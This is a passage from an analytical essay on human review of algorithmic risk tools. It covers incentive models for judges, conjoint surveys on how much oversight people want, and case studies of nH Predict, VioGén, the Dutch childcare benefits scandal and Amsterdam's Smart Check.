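McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this kind of pressure into a model. They start from the familiar threshold for jail, F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a needless jailing and M the cost of a mistaken release. To this they add a personal penalty, D, that the judge pays if a release goes wrong after the algorithm recommended jail. The judge's threshold for that defendant then falls to

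F / (F + M + D).

Suppose F and M are both 1, so the proper threshold is 50%. The tool puts a defendant's risk of missing court at 55% because of two missed hearings, and recommends jail. The judge learns that both notices went to an old address and correctly revises the risk to 35%. If D is 2, the expected costs are as follows:

| | Release | Jail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the public | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 |
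| Cost to the judge | 0.35 × (1 + 2) = 1.05 | 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 |

The public would be better off with release, but the judge chooses jail. The penalty has lowered the judge's threshold for jail to 25%, so the news about the old address would have changed the decision only if it had cut the risk by more than half. With 100 such defendants, the judge would jail 65 people needlessly to prevent 35 missed hearings. The court's records would show complete agreement with the tool and no missed hearings. An auditor might conclude that the judge had no private information, or that the tool was excellent.

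If the judge would have released these defendants without the tool, the recommendation made the decisions worse. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can happen in general, and that in some settings every possible recommendation is worse than none. They suggest recommending jail less often than the forecasts alone would justify, or withholding the recommendation when the forecast is least certain. In the example, 55% is so close to the threshold that the tool would probably make no recommendation, and the judge would release the defendant.

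The model assumes that judges interpret their private information correctly, but many don't. In the mid-Atlantic court described earlier, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so fear of blame did not force them to comply. Most would have done better by following the tool. A moderate penalty for overriding could improve decisions in a court like that by discouraging judges from acting on weak hunches. It would do the most harm where reviewers have important information that the algorithm lacks, as the Allegheny hotline workers did.

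### Changing what reviewers answer for

Recording reasons is the easiest remedy to adopt. Courts that ask for a reason only when a judge overrides the tool slightly increase D, because agreeing requires no explanation. They could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, before the judge sees the score. The reason should contain a fact that someone can check. A reason such as "Notices went to old address" allows a later reader to judge the override and may reveal an error in the data, whereas "flight risk" only restates the decision. Even good reasons are weak evidence of good judgement. In Chang's experiment, the group that wrote the most persuasive explanations made the least accurate forecasts.

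Scoring reviewers over many cases reduces the effect of luck and makes any single failure less frightening. It suits weather offices and forecasting teams well. A court would have to compare judges at equal release rates, using the methods from the section on court records, to avoid rewarding judges for jailing everyone who might embarrass them. Individual scores would still be very noisy. The judges in the mid-Atlantic study averaged about 610 cases each. Even if a judge with that many cases released everyone, the 95% margin of error around a misconduct rate of 16% would be about three percentage points, which is more than the 2.4 points that overrides added on average. Scoring groups of judges would be more reliable, and Tetlock and Mellers note that rewarding teams also gives people less reason to hoard information. But voters and newspapers will still judge by the single case, even if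 courts keep internal scores.

The other approach is to make the body that deploys the tool, or its developer, liable. A county, for example, chooses the tool's thresholds and can detect a systematic fault more easily than a judge can. Kentucky's legislature took on a similar responsibility, though a political one, when it publicly endorsed the lenient recommendation. An agency that is liable for its staff's overrides may press them to follow the tool, while one that is liable for the tool's errors may press them to override it. An agency would have neither incentive only if it were accountable for the decisions as a whole, whether or not staff followed the tool.

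Developers will face stricter rules under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but need not show that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone whose only loss was being refused a loan because of a bad credit score.

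A failed forecast also does not prove that a tool is defective, because some cases that a well-calibrated tool scores as low risk will still end badly. The fault worth penalising is poor calibration, and it would make little sense to hold a judge responsible for that, since judges see one case at a time.

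## Surveys and choice experiments: how much oversight people want

Mock jurors judge a system after something has gone wrong, but an agency about to adopt an algorithm wants to know beforehand how much human involvement people will insist on and what they would give up to get it. Asking them directly is not much use, because human review sounds good and respondents give up nothing by saying they want it. Many researchers instead use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between imperfect systems.

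### How a conjoint experiment works

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. They randomized each system's features, including who made the decision and the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

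Because the features are random, systems with and without human involvement are otherwise the same on average. Apart from chance, any difference in how often people choose them must therefore come from the human involvement. The estimates imply that respondents chose about 59% of the systems with human involvement and 32% of those in which AI decided alone, a gap of 27 percentage points. The table gives the effect of each feature.

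| Feature | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
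| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

In one pair from the experiment, System A's AI decides alone, gives no explanation, and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a human decides after seeing the AI's suggestion, applicants get an explanation, and 30% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected. The systems are otherwise identical. A's lower error rate is worth 28.5 points, while B's human and explanation are worth 41.5 together. If the effects simply add up, B should get about 63% of the choices (50 + 41.5 − 28.5). Without the explanation, the split would be almost even, so on average, having a person decide made up for 20 extra wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants.

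That exchange rate is only approximate. The effect of errors depends on the range of error rates the researchers chose, and would probably have been larger if they had tested rates up to 50%. The estimates also combine how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly prefer an algorithm but let any other difference between the systems determine their choice, while the other 40 reject every system without a human. The average effect would favour the human, even though most people would prefer the algorithm.

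### Whether people want review because it catches errors

Lawmakers require human review partly to correct errors and partly out of respect for the person concerned. Wang and colleagues examined whether applicants also care about more than errors. The value applicants placed on human re-review changed by less than three percentage points, up or down, as the system's error rate went from 10% to 30%. If they valued an appeal only because it can reverse a mistake, they should have valued it much more at the higher error rate. For human involvement, Wang and colleagues could not rule out a change of more than five points, but they found no support for the idea that its value rises with the error rate.

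They read this as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. That may be right, but respondents knew only that re-review was available, not how often it overturned a wrongful rejection. People making eight quick choices may also just look for the word "available" without working out how often they would need an appeal. Even the best system rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so an appeal was useful at every level tested.

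A larger experiment suggests that beliefs about accuracy explain much of the preference for humans. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, asked 9,000 people to choose between decision-makers for bail or bank loans. Each decision-maker was described as a human or an algorithm, with a given rate of crime or default and given false positive rates for white and minority people (in bail, the share of harmless defendants wrongly treated as dangerous). When these figures were equal, people tended to favour the human. This tendency came from respondents who expected humans to perform better in the real world, while those who expected algorithms to perform better preferred algorithms. Respondents gave the four performance measures, including the racial gap in false positives, much the same relative weight for humans and algorithms.

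If those respondents relied on their own beliefs despite the figures they were given, Wang's job seekers may have done so too. Part of the 27 points could then reflect disbelief that an automated system would reject only 10% of good applicants. An agency could change that belief by publishing good evidence of accuracy, but this would not satisfy applicants who want to be heard. Another difference between the experiments is that Wang's respondents imagined their own applications, while Bansak and Paulson studied the public as observers and voters.

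An earlier version, *Public Opinion on Fairness and Efficiency for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (2023), suggests that people's answers to ordinary surveys may not match their choices. Many respondents said they put fairness first, but the gap between racial groups had only a limited effect on which decision-maker they chose.

### Permits and other government decisions

Human involvement mattered much less in a British experiment on permits. For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019. Respondents compared systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits, in which an algorithm made between 25% and 100% of the decision and was right 80%, 90% or 99% of the time. The systems also differed in cost and transparency, among other things. Respondents generally preferred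 more human involvement, but accuracy and cost had much larger effects on their choices.

The different baselines probably explain part of the contrast with the hiring study. Wang's respondents could avoid a system in which AI decided alone. In Horvath's experiment, an administrator processed every application, even when the algorithm made "100% of the decision", so respondents chose between larger and smaller human shares of the decision. It is also hard to picture what an official who makes 25% of a decision does.

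Respondents wanted the least human input when the council gave out parking permits according to need and caring responsibilities and officials had a lot of discretion. In that case, they preferred to cap the human share at 25%, compared with 75% when officials had little discretion. Green's scheme, described earlier, by contrast gives decisions that need discretion mainly or solely to people. Respondents may have been worried about favouritism or about officials being swayed by a persuasive applicant, but their choices alone don't show why they wanted a cap.

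Horvath and colleagues also tested whether human involvement makes people more forgiving of an inaccurate, expensive or secretive system. They found little evidence that it does, so an agency can't count on a human reviewer to make the public accept a system with these flaws.

In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 American adults to each judge five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. Nine features of the proposals varied at random. What the programme did most affected whether people found a proposal acceptable and fair, while accuracy most affected whether they thought it efficient. Explanations, advance notice, the option of a hearing and human involvement all made proposals more acceptable. Only human involvement necessarily puts a person into every case, so an agency could offer the other three and still let the algorithm decide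 routine cases, with staff hearing those that people contest.

### Welfare claimants and everyone else

Most people who answer surveys about welfare algorithms will never be subject to one. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared benefit claimants with non-claimants in three experiments with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

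In the first two studies, participants rated on a scale of 0 to 100 whether they would rather have a public servant (0) or an AI program (100) handle an application. The AI was usually faster but wrongly refused more people. For Americans, a wait one week shorter made up for an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals, while for British participants it made up for an increase of 5 points. These figures show how participants weighed speed against wrongful refusals, and do not mean that most people would accept the trade. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average British answer was 45, which still slightly favours the public servant.

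In both countries, claimants were about six points less willing than non-claimants, on a 100-point scale, to let AI decide. The gap is modest, and willingness varied far more within each group than between the two. Dong and colleagues also asked non-claimants to answer as a claimant would. The non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 in Britain, where accurate guesses earned a small payment. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct.

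The third experiment asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Speed is the benefit governments usually advertise, but halving the waiting time raised a program's chance of being chosen by only 11 percentage points among claimants, compared with 19 among non-claimants. The two groups reacted much more similarly to errors. A ministry that set its error tolerance from a national poll would therefore misjudge how many errors claimants would accept in exchange for speed.

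Some of the British participants were also told that a refused claimant could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it had no detectable effect on their preferences, whereas re-review added almost 16 points in the hiring experiment. This may be because job seekers saw two systems side by side and could notice that one lacked an appeal, while the welfare participants saw only one. Real claimants also see only one system, so a side-by-side comparison may exaggerate how much an appeal would reassure them. They may care much more about an appeal once they have been refused.

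Gibbons (2025) registered a British experiment on child protection, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, with 2,211 planned participants, to measure how much accuracy people would give up for procedural safeguards. It separates missed children at risk from needless investigations of safe ones, two kinds of error that most of these studies combine or omit. It also compares a program that only makes a recommendation with one whose preliminary decision stands unless the social worker overrides it. The registry entry gives no results.

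### Officers and national security staff

Professionals influence adoption more directly than the public does, because they can choose not to use a tool. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 conjoint experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in AI across nine scenarios, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

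Average trust was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust was also lower under manual human operation than under shared control, so these officers did not simply want as much human control as possible. Performance mattered more, with trust falling by 0.31 when the AI caused the most civilian deaths instead of the fewest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, roughly as much as keeping a human involved, and American regulation raised it nearly as much. Institutional oversight evidently mattered to the officers, whereas a bias audit was the least popular safeguard among job seekers.

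Lushenko's scenario described Army forces using "a new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war and specified, among other details, whether it was ground-based and whether it carried out strikes. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but an officer who distrusts an autonomous weapon may feel differently about a program that estimates the chance of an invasion. Lushenko accepts that later experiments could ask about strategic deliberation explicitly.

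*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey that asked more directly about intelligence work. The respondents were 111 American practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Intelligence analysis and early warning was one of the most common choices when they were asked which functions could benefit from AI, with 73% selecting it. In written answers, many said that AI should assist analysts and that a person should check its output.

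The respondents also chose which limits on AI they would support:

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

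The survey question did not mention possible drawbacks of a limit, such as a slower response or a lost battle. A conjoint experiment that included them might find much less support for some of these limits, though probably not for the nuclear ones. The sample also came from professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it may overrepresent people who already care about AI risks. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

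When asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48% of respondents said it depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. Their most common worry about military AI, in the top three for 62%, was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could handle. Many respondents therefore want a human in charge but doubt that the human could keep up. Respondents had more confidence in testing, which 74% rated as effective or highly effective against catastrophic risks.

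### Accurate forecasts that analysts didn't use

In 2010, American intelligence agencies set up the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on their classified network. Officials traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date, and the price served as the crowd's probability. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and they proved more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet the agencies mostly ignored it, and one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it. Its funding ended in 2020.

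For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Fifteen cited bureaucratic politics, fourteen cited decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and twelve cited a lack of awareness that the forecasts were accurate. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned a lack of transparency.

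Part of the bureaucratic politics was that no office had the job of getting crowd forecasts into reports. A market also gives a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built careers on their expertise. One interviewee thought middle managers feared the forecasts because they "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Scoring seems to help weather forecasters, but it may also lead intelligence managers to avoid a forecasting tool.

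The lack of interest was partly reasonable. One interviewee argued that most big foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. In the notation used earlier, if a decision-maker's threshold F / (F + M) is 10%, both forecasts lead to the same action. But if the threshold is 30%, they lead to different actions. Few officials state their thresholds, so it is hard to know how often the difference would have mattered.

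The counts are rough because Samotin and colleagues based them mainly on answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, and counted a reason whenever any of the three researchers thought an answer related to it. The figure for transparency may also be low because people rarely used the market. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know about the method behind the forecast.

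Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality. Analysts would still make the judgement, but the rule would create a record of their overrides that could be scored later. Many interviewees thought a senior official asking to see the forecasts would give analysts more reason to use them than further proof of accuracy would.

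### Acceptance and accuracy

Preferences are direct evidence about legitimacy in the sense of whether people accept a procedure as a proper way to decide about them. Such acceptance has practical consequences. Dong and colleagues warn that people who distrust a welfare system may not apply for money they are entitled to. In their British experiment, people said that the arrangements they disliked most would also most reduce their trust in the government. This is a correlation between two answers from the same people, and the researchers did not follow them to see what they did.

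People's preferences in these experiments cannot show that oversight works, because the experiments set human involvement and accuracy separately. A job seeker might choose a system with a human reviewer and a 10% error rate, but in a real agency, adding the reviewer could raise or lower that rate. Suppose it raised the rate of wrongful rejections from 10% to 15%. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, the extra errors would reduce support for the system by about 7 points and the reviewer would increase it by 27, so people would still choose the less accurate system about 70% of the time.

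Respondents might knowingly accept that exchange, and if they value being judged by a person, that is a legitimate reason to provide one. But they need to know what they would give up, which only studies of actual decisions can measure. The child protection trial in *Better Together?* (2025), for example, estimated how human oversight changed disparities in investigations. An employer with such figures could show applicants the measured error rates with and without a reviewer in the next choice experiment, then ask which system they want.

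## Cases in which human review failed

An agency can give people the human reviewer they want, but the reviewer may change very little. Case reports are the best evidence of how this happens, because court files, leaked documents and public inquiries can show what a reviewer knew about a particular person and what managers told the reviewer to do. Large datasets usually leave this out. But journalists and inquiries investigate disasters and pay little attention to the files that reviewers handled well, so case reports can't show how often review fails. They also usually can't show whether people would have done better without the algorithm, because nobody decided the same cases without it.

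### nH Predict and nursing home stays

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages such care for insurers selling Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of 6 million earlier patients. Its main output is a number of days, so it is not a risk forecast in the strict sense, but staff face the same choice between accepting and overriding it.

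Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the program for the health news site STAT in 2023, in articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told them that the length of past stays also depended on whether patients could afford to stay longer and had family to help at home. Even a perfect forecast of how long similar patients stay would therefore not show how long a particular patient needs to stay.

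#### The Walter case

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes that month recorded that she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria.

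More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The facts that contradicted the estimate were in her records all along, so they were available to the reviewer.

#### Who could approve and who could deny

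UnitedHealth Group, America's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to a physician, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. The company had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

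On paper, this makes it easier to extend a stay than to end one. But according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, in 2022 naviHealth set these coordinators a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it lowered this to less than 1%. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay about 101 days in total.

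One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a recent busy week. If 27 patients each had a projected stay of 17 days, the 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days in total. One patient who needed another week would exceed the target unless others left early. The 3% target would have allowed almost 14 extra days.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she attributed to her caseload. She and two other former case managers said the physicians refused most of their requests to extend stays. In 2021, employees complained that physicians were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

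A training document also told staff how to respond when a nurse thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. Staff were to say that the projection already compared the patient with similar people, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" This reverses the usual purpose of human review, which is to notice when a patient is different.

#### The companies' reply

naviHealth told STAT that the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures of performance, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth says that only physicians deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. A naviHealth manager said the company trains physicians to read every document in a case.

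The Walter records show a physician citing the estimate, but they concern another insurer and date from just before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. For UnitedHealth's patients, the evidence comes mainly from internal documents and a few former employees, some anonymous. These employees may not be typical of the 2,000 coordinators, but the targets were written down, so the evidence for them does not depend on anyone's memory.

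The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care. A physician could therefore make every denial personally while the algorithm influenced when a case was considered for denial and the targets influenced what the coordinator recommended.

Close agreement between projected and actual stays would not show that the projections were accurate here, because staff were trying to make the stays match them.

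#### What the denial figures show

UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to a Senate investigation quoted in testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The rise coincided with the use of naviHealth and its algorithm, nH Predict. But the rate covers several kinds of care, and UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals. Better-staffed reviews or stricter managers could have raised the rate without any algorithm.

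The lawsuit described below alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal (CBS News, *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower.

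*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general, gives firmer numbers on a related decision, whether to admit someone to a nursing home at all. It examined 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14% of requests, while insurers deciding for themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

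Across all 19 insurers, patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. At least 17% of all denials were therefore wrong by the insurers' own later judgement, and the figure could be as high as 99% if every unappealed denial was wrong too. Even 17% is a high error rate for a process that ends with a physician's review. These figures do not measure nH Predict's accuracy, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for admission decisions in May 2023.

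#### The lawsuit

Families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Federal Medicare law blocked most of the families' claims, but Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, let the contract claims continue. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance agreements that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The families also argue, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that they overpaid for their insurance because the price included a human review they did not get.

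In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. It may keep the source code and data private. That seems sensible, because the code would reveal little about whether a coordinator felt free to disagree.

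No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may change. In September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence, extended a deadline for the families' experts and asked both sides to propose further extensions.

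A similar case against Humana, another naviHealth customer, is proceeding, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Case managers were the first to face the families' anger. Lynch told relatives who screamed at her that she was only the messenger, a position close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

### VioGén and repeated partner violence

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to forecast whether a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. In the version used in the early 2020s, an officer interviewed her and entered the answers to 35 yes-or-no questions. The program then assigned one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, which determined how much protection the police gave her.

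The officer saw the score and also met the woman. Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, which is sensible if missing a danger is worse than sending an unnecessary patrol. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in The New York Times in 2024 that police accepted the score about 95% of the time. This could reflect automation bias or honest agreement, but officers may also have avoided raising the level because doing so commits the force to more work.

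Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

The judge was supposed to be a second check, but a judge who relies on the same score can repeat its error. In 2020 a Spanish court held the state liable for failing to assess the danger properly and to protect her.

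Satariano and Toll Pifarré also found that 55 of 98 murdered women whose cases had gone through a judicial review had scores of negligible or low, so a low score did not guarantee safety. Still, the program apparently did separate higher from lower risk. About 83% of active cases had negligible or low scores, so if the scores contained no information, one would expect about 81 of the 98 deaths in those groups. Women with higher scores were killed at nearly four times the rate of the others. The comparison is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different years, and police protection may have prevented some deaths among women with higher scores.

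The ministry replied that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women assessed had later been killed, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. The second figure doesn't isolate VioGén's effect, because policing, the law and women's willingness to report violence also changed. In 2019 the ministry added a separate estimate of the risk of murder. A new version in 2025 removed the negligible level, so every woman in the system now gets at least the protection that comes with a low rating, without an officer having to override the rating.

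### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to forecast which claims for childcare benefits were likely to be wrong or fraudulent. The model was trained on earlier claims and scored new ones. Officials examined the claims with the highest scores.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, found that officials who manually reviewed high-risk cases received no information about why the model had given a family that rating. If reviewers know that the model flagged a missing invoice, they can look for the invoice. Without a reason, they have to search the whole claim and may treat any small irregularity as confirmation that the family is suspect.

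Officials could demand evidence, stop payments and reclaim money, but they had less freedom to be lenient. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not document a €200 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. An official who correctly confirmed a trivial error in a file the model had flagged could still ruin a family. The inquiries cover these rules in much more detail than the time reviewers spent on each file.

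The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality in the model and called this discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also blamed parliament for passing harsh rules, ministers for pressing for action against fraud, and judges for upholding the demands for repayment for years.

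Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million later that year. Families are still receiving compensation.

The model was responsible for only part of the scandal. Officials also targeted hundreds of families for using particular childminding agencies, without needing a score. This is some of the clearest evidence in the four cases of how people acted without the algorithm, and they behaved no better. Removing the model would have ended one unfair way of choosing families but left the repayment rules in place.

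### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about that scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model to forecast which welfare applications should be investigated for errors or fraud. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the project in MIT Technology Review in 2025. The city left out nationality and gender and chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. A caseworker would investigate each flagged application, and the model could not deny anyone welfare.

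The city also tested the model for unfairness before relying on it. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data. The adjusted version looked fairer on old cases. In 2023 the city piloted the model on new applications, and caseworkers investigated those it flagged.

The bias returned, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did not reduce the number of investigations, and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right applications to investigate. The city ended the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, answered publicly for the decision. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the model from early on.

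Officials could see this bias because they had pooled the caseworkers' results, as in the institutional oversight that Green proposes. They needed a live test to find it, since the earlier tests on old cases had been reassuring.

When the city stopped the model, it went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, and they can be biased too. The case shows only that a city can stop a tool when it has run a pilot, the results are clearly disappointing and a politician is willing to abandon the investment. The decision would have been harder if the model had saved a lot of money but treated one group worse.

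### Information, time, incentives and authority

| Case | Information | Time | Incentives | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Coordinators had medical notes and contact with patients | 27 to 40 patients for one case manager | Reported targets rewarded agreement | Coordinators could approve care; physicians could refuse it |
| VioGén | Officers met the woman; the judge also had the score | About five hours of interviews in the Escarraman case | A higher level meant more police work | Officers could raise the level; judges could order protection |
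| Dutch benefits | Officials had a score without reasons | Little evidence about time per file | Political pressure to find fraud | Broad power to reclaim money, little room for leniency |
| Amsterdam | Officials had pooled results by group | A pilot lasting months | The city had publicly committed itself to fairness | Officials could stop the whole project |

A remedy for one of these failures may not work for another. An explanation of the score might have helped the Dutch officials but would have done little for naviHealth's case managers, who already knew why they disagreed and reportedly risked their jobs by saying so. Smaller caseloads would have helped the case managers gather evidence, but they would still have had to meet the target. In Spain, officers already had the time and authority to raise González Escarraman's score. More of either would probably not have saved her unless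 someone had also told the judge to assess the danger afresh.

Reviewers who had authority only over single cases also could not correct some of these faults. A Dutch official who could clear one family had no power to remove nationality from the model, and a naviHealth physician could extend one stay without being able to abolish the target. Amsterdam's officials could withdraw the tool itself, and did so before the model became part of the city's routine work.
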